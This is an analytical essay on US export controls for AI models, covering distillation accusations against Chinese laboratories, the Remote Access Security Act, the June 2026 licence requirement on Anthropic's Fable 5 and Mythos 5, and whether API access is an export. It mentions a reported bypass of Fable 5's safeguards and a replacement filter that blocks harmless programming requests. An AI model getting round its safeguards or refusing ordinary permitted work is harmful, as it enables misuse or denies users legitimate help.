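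*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed the limits of distillation by training small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought these student models were close to ChatGPT. More careful tests found that the students had learned ChatGPT's confident style but had gained little factual knowledge or ability on tasks missing from the examples. The two experiments are fairly consistent, since training on answers can draw out and sharpen abilities in a student that is already strong but cannot easily make up for a weak one.

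### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. The most detailed public figures came from Anthropic in February 2026. Its *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, about 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best-known of the three. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini models.

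Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic based its attributions on account data, network addresses and information from other companies, none of which it published in full. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it accused and has long supported chip controls. But it could have undercounted, since it could report only the activity it had noticed.

If each of the 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, or about 64 gigabytes of text, roughly 3 per cent of the size of a two-terabyte weight file. They would have left through the channel that customers pay to use, so even perfect protection of the weight file would not have stopped them. No licence requirement on weights would have applied to them either.

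The synthetic-data rule in ECCN 4E091 would not have helped much either, because the 16 billion tokens are about 0.1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token training run, far below the rule's 10 per cent threshold. American rules also would not normally cover a Chinese laboratory's weights unless it had used controlled American chips. Published weights are exempt in any case, and many Chinese laboratories publish theirs.

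Companies can restrict their customers more than the law requires. Anthropic already refused to serve China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by businesses based in countries it does not serve. This test resembles the ownership test BIS had written for weights, but it applies to model outputs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. Breaking those terms can breach the contract, but it does not by itself violate export law.

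The US government took up the complaint in public. The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that three American security agencies issued an advisory on 8 September 2026 accusing six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). Distillation is a standard technique, but the American complaint is about consent, since the models' owners forbid this use of them.

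It is less clear how much distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one cause among several. The second view seems better supported. On the same assumption about length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to about a hundred-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens it reported using to train V3. Well-chosen examples late in training can have an effect far out of proportion to their number, but they only work well if the student model's developer already has engineers, data and a great deal of computing power.

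Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a laboratory needs chips to train on the teacher model's answers. That is true, but the most expensive part of the work, training the teacher, has already happened on someone else's chips, so a laboratory short of chips has more reason to distil. Distillation has since also become an argument for treating access to a model as an export.

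### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on a different gap in the export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them over the internet, and BIS had long held that renting out computing power is a service outside the EAR. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed amending ECRA to let the Commerce Department control "remote access" alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

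His first bill passed the House without a recorded vote on 9 September 2024. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), as printed in the Congressional Record, applied when a foreign person used the functions of an item on the Commerce Control List over a network in a way that might seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Its examples included training a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, using a quantum computer for cyberattacks, and using hacking tools. The Senate did not act, and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

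Lawler tried again in April 2025 with the broader *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). This version dropped the examples, the control-list limit and the test of risk, and it let the department add other forms of access by regulation. The House restored a test of risk before passing the bill. Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons had introduced a much narrower version with the same title in December 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025).

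| | House bill, 2024 | House bill, April 2025 | House bill as passed, January 2026 | Senate bill, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | On the Commerce Control List | Any under US jurisdiction | Any under US jurisdiction | On the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | People, companies and governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
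| Kind of access | Any network connection | Any network connection, or others the department adds | Any network connection | Rented cloud infrastructure, from outside the United States |
| Risk | Use "may pose" a serious risk | No test | Department finds that use "could pose" a serious risk | Department finds that use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | None | None | After 10 years |

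The difference in wording could matter a good deal for AI. The House's "could pose" would let officials act on a forecast about a new model or chip, while the Senate's "has demonstrated" would require evidence that the risk had already appeared.

Neither bill requires a licence by itself. The department would first have to make its finding and then write a rule, and it would have to keep Congress informed but would not need its approval. The *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed by the House, also defines remote access as access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". This wording is odd because it seems to describe the foreign user's state of mind, although the service provider is the one that most needs to know how careful it must be. The bill does at least leave the standard for criminal guilt unchanged.

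The House debated the remote access bill on 12 January 2026. In Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga argued that if "you can't buy it," you should not be able to rent it either. Gabe Amo, the Democrat managing his party's time, supported the bill but blamed Trump for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to a statement from Lawler carried by Capitol Releases.

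In May 2025, BIS claimed that its existing rules on weapons and military intelligence could apply when foreigners train models remotely on controlled chips. In November 2026, it restricted remote access by controlling exports of the chips that data centres use to provide it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed both versions of the bill, therefore overstated its case when it argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for such training. The bill would give BIS direct authority over remote access, including when no chip crosses a border.

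### Whether the bill reaches models

Most supporters talked about chips. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, gives the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. Both versions of the bill would cover that case once the department had made its finding. It is harder to tell whether they would cover a model served through an API, and the answer differs between the two versions.

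The House version of the bill probably covers API access to American models with unpublished weights. Those weights are under US jurisdiction even if they match no entry on the control list, and the bill covers any item under US jurisdiction. Baker McKenzie, in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, interprets the definition of remote access as including software used over the internet as well as rented machines, though the firm thinks the required finding of risk may exclude some services. The definition applies to foreign persons of any nationality who use an item from another location, even within the United States, such as a French student in Boston who queries a model in Virginia.

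A laboratory could object that a customer who receives only answers has not had "access to an item", because the weights stay out of reach. The 2024 bill dealt with this by covering access "to use the functions of the item", which describes querying a model well. The House later dropped those words, but the passed text still directs the department to consider the risk from "use of the item", so the objection looks weak.

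Read literally, the House definition could also cover a foreigner who queries a published model on an American server. The model itself is outside the EAR, but every query runs on chips, and the chips in a modern data centre are often on the control list.

The Senate version almost certainly does not reach ordinary API access. It covers only "Infrastructure as a Service" as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce agency, defines it. Customers of such a service rent processing power and storage and run their own software. Someone who queries a model through an API uses the provider's software on machines the provider chooses. The Senate version would cover a Chinese company that rented controlled chips to run an open-weight model, but not one that sent the same questions to a closed model's API.

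The limit to listed items has the same effect on weights. ECCN 4E091, the entry for weights, was still formally on the control list when the senators introduced their bill. Since that entry was removed, the list has had no entry for weights that the Senate bill could cover.

The floor debate does little to clarify what the House meant. Huizenga spoke of restricting China's access to "our most advanced AI technologies", which could include models. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told members that the bill covered "foreign persons of concern" from four countries, but that phrase comes from the Senate version and was not in the bill they were debating. A court would start with the text, which is broad. In June 2026, the House vote also became evidence in the argument over whether existing law already covers access to a model.

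The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. Baker McKenzie doubted that the bill was politically important enough for full debate on the Senate floor, but thought it might have enough support to pass by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it as in committee in June 2026. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

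### Other bills

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the bill that would have restricted models most directly. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors, he proposed banning exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China and imports of them from China. The bill, which made no progress, was worded so generally that it could have covered weights, code and possibly research, and it had no computing threshold to exempt weak models.

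The bills that gained support dealt with hardware. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate added it to the annual defence policy bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law. By July 2026, an article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, *Tech* (2026), reported that three more proposals were in a package of amendments to the next defence bill:

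- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in sales of AI chips to countries such as China, and ban sales of the most advanced ones for 18 months.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips abroad, to catch smuggling.

The technology industry opposed all three, and the administration had not taken a public position. None would have stopped a laboratory from selling its weights to a Chinese company or answering that company's queries.

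The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, concerned remote access but was much milder than Lawler's bill. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Reporting would be voluntary, so a provider could stay silent to keep a good customer.

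Pressure for a chip law grew in November, amid a controversy over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported on 24 November 2026 that many Republicans expected a bill to tighten controls, possibly with enough votes to override a veto. Cotton, a sponsor of the Senate's remote access bill, said he had warned the administration from the start that China was getting advanced chips through smuggling and remote access.

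## The June 2026 licence requirement for two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply either of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to a foreign person anywhere in the world. The department acted without the House's remote access bill, which was still in a Senate committee. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that night. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for customers from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the requirement the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

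### From release to shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. The order called for a voluntary process in which the government would vet the most powerful models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Federal agencies had not yet set up the process when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

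Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. It put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, particularly in cyberattacks. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

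### What the letter required

Lawyers had to guess at the order's legal basis until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It was an is-informed letter from BIS, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and addressed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the main sentence, in which BIS told Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". BIS grants this type of license on a specific application.

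According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement also covered deemed exports, so Anthropic needed a licence to release either model to its own foreign employees in the United States. "Foreign person" had its usual meaning in the EAR, which excludes permanent residents but includes organisations not incorporated in the United States.

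Lutnick cited two authorities, section 1758 of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Section 1758, the emerging-technology provision that BIS had struggled to apply to AI since 2018, allows interim controls on technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

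Lutnick named that risk in the letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but gave no evidence for it. Harvard Law Review notes that he also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A worldwide requirement is a poor fit for a rule about a few countries' military intelligence, since it applied equally to people with no connection to that work, such as an accountant in Canada. A customer soon sued, challenging the government's authority.

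The order's main sentence does not mention queries or API access. Anthropic described the order more broadly, as a directive to suspend "all access" by any foreign national, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick seems to have meant it that way. When Amodei told him that evening that the company could not keep the model available under this rule, Lutnick answered "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

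The requirement was to last until BIS sent another letter changing or withdrawing it. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence through BIS's online system and warned of civil and criminal penalties.

### Two accounts of the cause

The administration blamed Anthropic for not acting on a warning. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the weakness, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

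Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It examined a demonstration and found that the model had identified a few minor, known software flaws. It said other public models could find them too, so withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people was disproportionate.

| Point in dispute | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the letter | Hours of talks from early Friday | A call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
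| The company's response | It dismissed the problem and refused to act | It explained why the finding was minor |
| Seriousness | The bypass opened up dangerous cyber abilities | The results were routine defensive work |
| Comparison with other models | No other model had reached the level of Mythos | Several weaker models gave the same results |

Officials were judging what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic was judging what the reported method had actually got out of it, so their two comparisons with other models are compatible. A weak result could still be a sign that a worse failure was possible. Settling that would have required testing whether the method could also unlock abilities that weaker models lacked.

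Anthropic has the better evidence on what the method achieved. On 30 June it reported that less capable models it had tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. If so, a Chinese agency could have used a domestic model to get anything in Amazon's report, despite the licence requirement. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read the report, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with it, though Anthropic had chosen to show it to her. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, but few if any signatories besides Moussouris had seen the report.

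The administration's complaint about Anthropic's response is harder to dismiss. Anthropic left Fable 5 running after the 1 p.m. call, and within three weeks it had trained a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. It could probably have paused the model while it did that work. But if the company's account is right, the administration gave it a 90-minute deadline with no explanation, which was a poor way to ask for a pause.

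In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of the Commerce Department, S&P Global (2026) reported. Officials had received Amazon's report less than a day before the letter went out, so they had little time to evaluate the bypass itself. Anthropic later said that the centre's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

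Bad relations between Anthropic and the government also influenced the decision. The company was already in court with the Pentagon over restrictions on its business, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that personality clashes had contributed to the hasty choice of such a blunt measure.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An email address, a payment card and an approximate location do not show whether a customer is a citizen.

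A rough check would have been risky. If a million foreign persons tried to use the model and a hurried screen stopped 99.9 per cent of them, 1,000 would still get in. If BIS treated each as one violation and sought the maximum fixed civil penalty of $374,474 for each, the total would be about $374 million. BIS would be unlikely to seek that much from a company that had tried to comply, but Anthropic also had to consider criminal liability if it kept serving people it knew were probably foreign.

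Mythos 5 had few customers and Anthropic knew who they were, so screening them should have been easier. However, an American bank or software company usually employs some foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not see which employees were sending queries. It would have needed each customer to sort its own employees by nationality first.

### What screening would take

If using a model counts as exporting it, a developer under such an order has to check both where users are and who they are. A cautious reading of the letter gives these results:

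| User | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No |
| US citizen working in Paris | Yes, because France is a foreign destination |
| Brazilian citizen with US permanent residence, in Texas | No |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa, in Chicago | Yes |
| Canadian citizen in Toronto | Yes |

It is unclear whether the order covers an American in Paris. Anthropic described the order as covering only foreign nationals, but the letter's wording also covers exports to any destination.

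Location is easier to check than nationality. A developer can estimate it from a user's internet address, although a virtual private network can disguise it. Anthropic already kept its models out of China and some other countries, but a location check would not identify a Canadian in Chicago as a foreign national. To establish nationality, Anthropic would need a passport, a naturalisation certificate or a similar document, and some way to match the document to the person. A driving licence would not be enough, because American states also issue them to foreigners. Anthropic would then have to stop verified customers from lending out their accounts, and protect a large store of identity documents from theft.

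A company normally has to know a foreign employee's country to decide whether a deemed export needs a licence. Because the June letter's requirement applied worldwide, the company only had to know whether someone was a foreign person.

A website that asked "Are you a US citizen?" would wrongly turn away millions of permanent residents, as well as refugees and people with asylum. To admit them, it would have to accept several kinds of immigration document, some of which expire while the holder's status is still valid. Status can also change during a subscription, so one check at registration might not be enough.

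**Corporate accounts.** A company incorporated in Delaware is not a foreign person, even if its parent is in Shanghai. In this respect the letter was looser than the January 2025 control on weights, which followed ownership to the ultimate parent. But the Delaware company's foreign employees are still foreign persons. The developer may see only one API key for a workforce of 5,000, so it would have to rely on the customer to restrict the key to eligible staff in the United States, keep a list of them and certify its accuracy. If the customer's software answers questions from the public, the customer in turn may not know which of its users are foreign persons.

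**Cloud resellers.** Customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services manage the accounts. Anthropic would depend on the cloud companies' checks, and the cloud companies would depend on checks by their own clients. A cloud company might also hold copies of the weights, so Anthropic would have to find out where the copies were and who was using them. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that a provider might keep sending their requests to a suspended model through a managed service.

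An AI agent carries out a task through many steps, often without a person watching. It has no nationality, so a company has to identify the person it works for. If an engineer in Bangalore reports a fault and an agent in Virginia queries Fable 5 to repair it, the engineer is arguably the user, although he never logged in to the model. The company would need to record who started each task and send that information with the query. When an agent starts work on a schedule, the nearest equivalent to a user is the person who set up the work or receives the results.

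Anthropic can establish its employees' immigration status more easily than its customers', because American employers already have to check that new staff are allowed to work in the country. Doing without its foreign employees would be harder. The January 2025 rule exempted permanent employees of American laboratories, but the June letter did not. Rozenshtein noted that barring foreign employees from the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. An order that also covered use of the model would have prevented those researchers from even testing it.

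A developer could eventually build all of this, at least for business customers who sign contracts and have compliance departments. For a consumer product, it would have to ask every American user for identity documents. Nobody could have done either in the few hours between the letter and the shutdown.

### What customers lost and what lawyers advised

Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers had an alternative. But a company that has tuned its instructions to one model has to test them again on another, and in a regulated industry it may also need internal approval before switching. Some companies may not have known they were using Fable 5, because their software automatically adopted the newest model.

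Companies with foreign staff had another reason to worry. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5 and sued the government on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). Both its American and Canadian staff lost access to the model.

Organisations using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their own systems also lost time. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that defenders were running out of time to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI. The security executive Alex Stamos, who wrote the letter to Lutnick, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers and installing open-weight models. He was campaigning against the controls and gave no figures, but the precaution makes sense, since an order to a developer cannot disable weights that a customer already holds.

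Greenberg Traurig advised customers to trace every direct and indirect connection to the two models. That meant checking model names and aliases, the rules that send a query to one model or another, and the fallback used when a model is unavailable. They should then:

- find out which employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the models, and whether any were foreign nationals;
- disable or redirect those connections;
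- keep records of when access stopped and which model replaced it;
- check the replacement against their contracts, data-handling rules and testing procedures;
- review whether suppliers could still send requests to a suspended model.

The firm also told companies to reconsider their controls for any frontier model, since others might be restricted too. That was sensible, although a small business could hardly screen its staff for a restriction that did not yet exist. A plan for switching models quickly would have helped more companies and been useful in an ordinary outage too.

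Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) focused on suppliers. If BIS applied the letter's reasoning broadly, a company selling AI-driven cloud services might need licences for its foreign customers and for foreign employees who maintain its systems. On a narrower reading, BIS was concerned only with these two models' ability to help attackers. Mayer Brown thought cybersecurity tools that can find software weaknesses were particularly at risk of similar orders.

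### The partner list

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to grant a licence or withdraw the requirement. They also asked whether he had evaluated other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

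On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the control on Mythos 5 but not on Fable 5. He wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The annex named more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

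American organisations needed an exemption from the export control because some of their employees, such as engineers at a power company in Georgia, are foreign persons. The exemption allowed a small group of customers to use the model without sorting their staff by nationality.

| | Ordinary licence | 26 June exemption |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The exporter applies | The department changed its own requirement after talks |
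| Who decides | BIS, with review by the State, Defense and Energy departments | The Commerce Secretary |
| What it covers | The recipients and uses in the application | Listed organisations and their foreign employees |
| How long it lasts | Generally four years | Until the Secretary changes it |
| Standard | BIS's review policies, where it has published them | "Appropriate safeguards", with no published test |

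Kessler confirmed in July that is-informed letters do not need the other departments' formal approval. That let Lutnick impose the control in a day and ease it in two weeks. But an organisation missing from the annex had no published standard to meet to be added, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". An ordinary licence would have given a customer more certainty, although processing separate applications for all the foreign staff at 100 organisations would have been far slower.

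The exemption also meant that, for four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, still required a licence.

Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead identify the technical features that worried it and then publish a temporary control in the 0Y521 series, as it had for geospatial software in 2020. Every developer could then see what was controlled.

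### The lifting of the controls

Lutnick wrote to Brown again on 30 June to lift the controls, which had lasted 18 days. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model, and this expressly included deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, with access through the large cloud companies to follow.

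The letter linked the decision to Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, DW reported, citing a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic publicly committed to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" describes what a licensing authority does, although the June executive order had made review voluntary.

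Fable 5 returned to customers with a new filter that blocked more harmless programming requests than the old one. When the filter blocked a request, Fable 5 told the user and then passed the request to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 no longer needed an export licence, but access remained restricted, and Anthropic was still working with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, should have it.

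When Lutnick eased the requirements on 26 June, he kept the right to tighten them again if circumstances changed. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, reported that the 30 June letter contained a similar warning and that he could also restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

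## Whether access to a model through an API is an export

Most foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 never received a copy of either model. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for foreign access. Under the rules then in force, these users' ordinary use of a model on an American server was probably not an export, although some of the answers they received could have been.

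According to HEAL Security, the order covered exports, reexports, in-country transfers and deemed exports. None of these clearly describes a user abroad who queries a model through an API.

### Weights, answers and use

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control: the models' weights, dangerous content the models could produce, and any access to the running models. The EAR's definitions give a different result for each.

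| What BIS controls | Customer abroad | Foreign customer in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that stay on an American server | No export | No deemed export |
| Answers containing unpublished technology | Export | Deemed export |
| Use of the running model | Disputed, probably not an export | Disputed, probably not a deemed export |

API access most clearly does not export a model's weights, since a customer's query neither moves nor reveals them. A control on weights would have restricted Anthropic's foreign staff and any new copies on foreign servers, but it would not have given the company a reason to end public access.

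Mayer Brown observe that BIS had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but only in a list of forms that information can take, such as blueprints and formulas. The word has been there since at least 1996, long before companies sold access to language models.

### Answers as technology

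The government's best argument from the existing text is that a model's answers can release technology. BIS's *Release*, the section of the EAR that defines the term, counts "oral or written exchanges" of technology with a foreign person as a release, and an API answer is a written exchange. Rozenshtein adds that technology includes information necessary to develop or use items the EAR cover, such as software for cyberattacks.

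ECCN 4E001 on the Commerce Control List already covered technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or change how a program runs. If Fable 5 had taught a customer in Lagos to write such a program, Anthropic might have exported controlled technology even though the model never left its server. BIS's opinions on cloud computing would not have protected the company, because BIS had said in 2014 that a cloud service can export technology without exporting its software.

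However, this argument supports a much narrower control than the one Lutnick imposed. The EAR does not cover published information or information that does not meet its definition of technology, such as the summary of a contract. The entry on intrusion software also makes an exception for reporting flaws to the people who can fix them, which is close to what Anthropic said the disputed method had been used for. Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models by name, and Harvard Law Review points out that he did not mention particular outputs or identify any controlled items that those outputs would help someone develop.

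The government could reply that nobody can sort a model's answers before it writes them, so the only sure way to stop the dangerous ones is to stop foreign access. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need a justification of this kind, which depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked. The argument is reasonable as policy if a model supplies attack tools, but it is weak as a reading of the EAR because an unwritten answer cannot have revealed anything.

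BIS could have taken the narrower step of telling Anthropic that any answer containing technology for intrusion software needed a licence, and left the company to decide whether its filters were good enough to keep serving foreigners. Civil penalties under the EAR do not require proof of intent, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to be careful. The rule would have been harder to police, because BIS would have had to find the offending answers among millions of harmless ones.

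### Distillation and release

Harvard Law Review expects the government to argue that API access amounts to release because customers can distill the model. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If a customer can take away much of what makes a model valuable, it seems artificial to rely on the fact that the weights never moved.

Since 2016, BIS has held that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. This makes it difficult to treat API access as an export, since a user of Fable 5 sees no weights, source code or description of the architecture.

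Harvard Law Review also draws a comparison with object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but BIS's definition of *export* still excludes object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make answering a question a deemed export.

The comparison is good but does not cover every user, because the exclusion applies only to transfers inside the United States. For customers abroad, Anthropic would have to rely on the simpler point that neither the code nor the weights crossed the border. The comparison also understates the difference between reverse engineering, which recovers an approximation of the original program, and distillation, which produces a different model with its own weights.

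The moment of release is also hard to identify. In the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. No single answer revealed the model, and most customers never try to copy it. Distillation is a serious reason for Congress or BIS to write a rule about bulk collection of outputs, but it is weak grounds for treating every foreigner's first question as a release of the whole model.

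### The breadth of ECRA

The statute allows the government to define "export" more broadly than the regulations currently do. ECRA's definition "includes" sending an item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The word "includes" suggests that the list may be incomplete. The EAR's definition begins with "means", which normally makes a list complete. BIS says that this part of the EAR describes how far it has used its legal authority, not the limits of that authority.

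BIS could therefore try to extend its definition to remote use by amending the EAR, and a court might accept the new definition. But Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on exports, reexports and in-country transfers without amending the existing definitions of those terms. An agency normally has to change its own regulation before departing from it.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer at Centre Law Group, finds the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. On this view, officials who fear a leak should stop the deemed export first and settle the technical arguments later. The point about intangible technology is right, and the urgency is understandable, but Loveless assumes that using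 the model is a deemed export, which is the question in dispute.

ECRA also contains evidence against a broad reading of "export". It separately directs the President to control what Americans do in connection with weapons of mass destruction, missiles and foreign military intelligence services, whether or not they export anything. If answering a foreigner's query were an export, Congress would have had less need to provide separately for services to these customers.

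### API keys, cloud opinions and the House bill

The government could also make an argument under the EAR based on the API key, the string of characters that a customer's program sends with each query to show that it has an account. Since December 2024, BIS has controlled software keys in the same way as the software they let people use. Read literally, that rule could cover API keys, since they allow customers to use the model.

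The provision seems to be meant for keys that unlock a copy of the software the customer already has, which an API key does not do. It describes a company that exports software together with its key and later has to renew the licence for a customer who has since been added to the Entity List. The provision also covers keys to hardware, so on the literal reading, every foreign account with an American cloud company could be an export of the controlled chips in its data centres. That would have reversed BIS's position on cloud computing, and BIS is unlikely to have done so in a paragraph about licence keys.

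That position was the main practical obstacle for the government. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated the remote use of computers and software as a service, and Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The government could fairly say that BIS wrote the opinions for particular companies before modern AI models existed, and that BIS may change its mind. But companies had relied on them for years, and BIS could hardly expect the rest of the industry to follow a new reading sent privately to one firm. A company facing penalties for ordinary API service could have argued that it had no fair warning.

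In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown tre
 the bill as a legislative judgment that BIS needed more authority. The bill is some evidence of what members thought, but when courts interpret an older statute, they usually give little weight to a bill that has passed only one chamber. Congress also sometimes legislates just to remove doubt. The regulations and BIS's own explanations of them are much better evidence.

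### Interim controls under section 4817(b)(1)

Even if access were an export, Lutnick needed a legal basis for requiring a licence. He relied partly on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA's provision on emerging technologies, which allows interim controls such as "informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress had therefore expressly approved the kind of letter he sent.

The power applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. That subsection sets out the process of interagency study and public comment that BIS had struggled to apply to AI since 2018.

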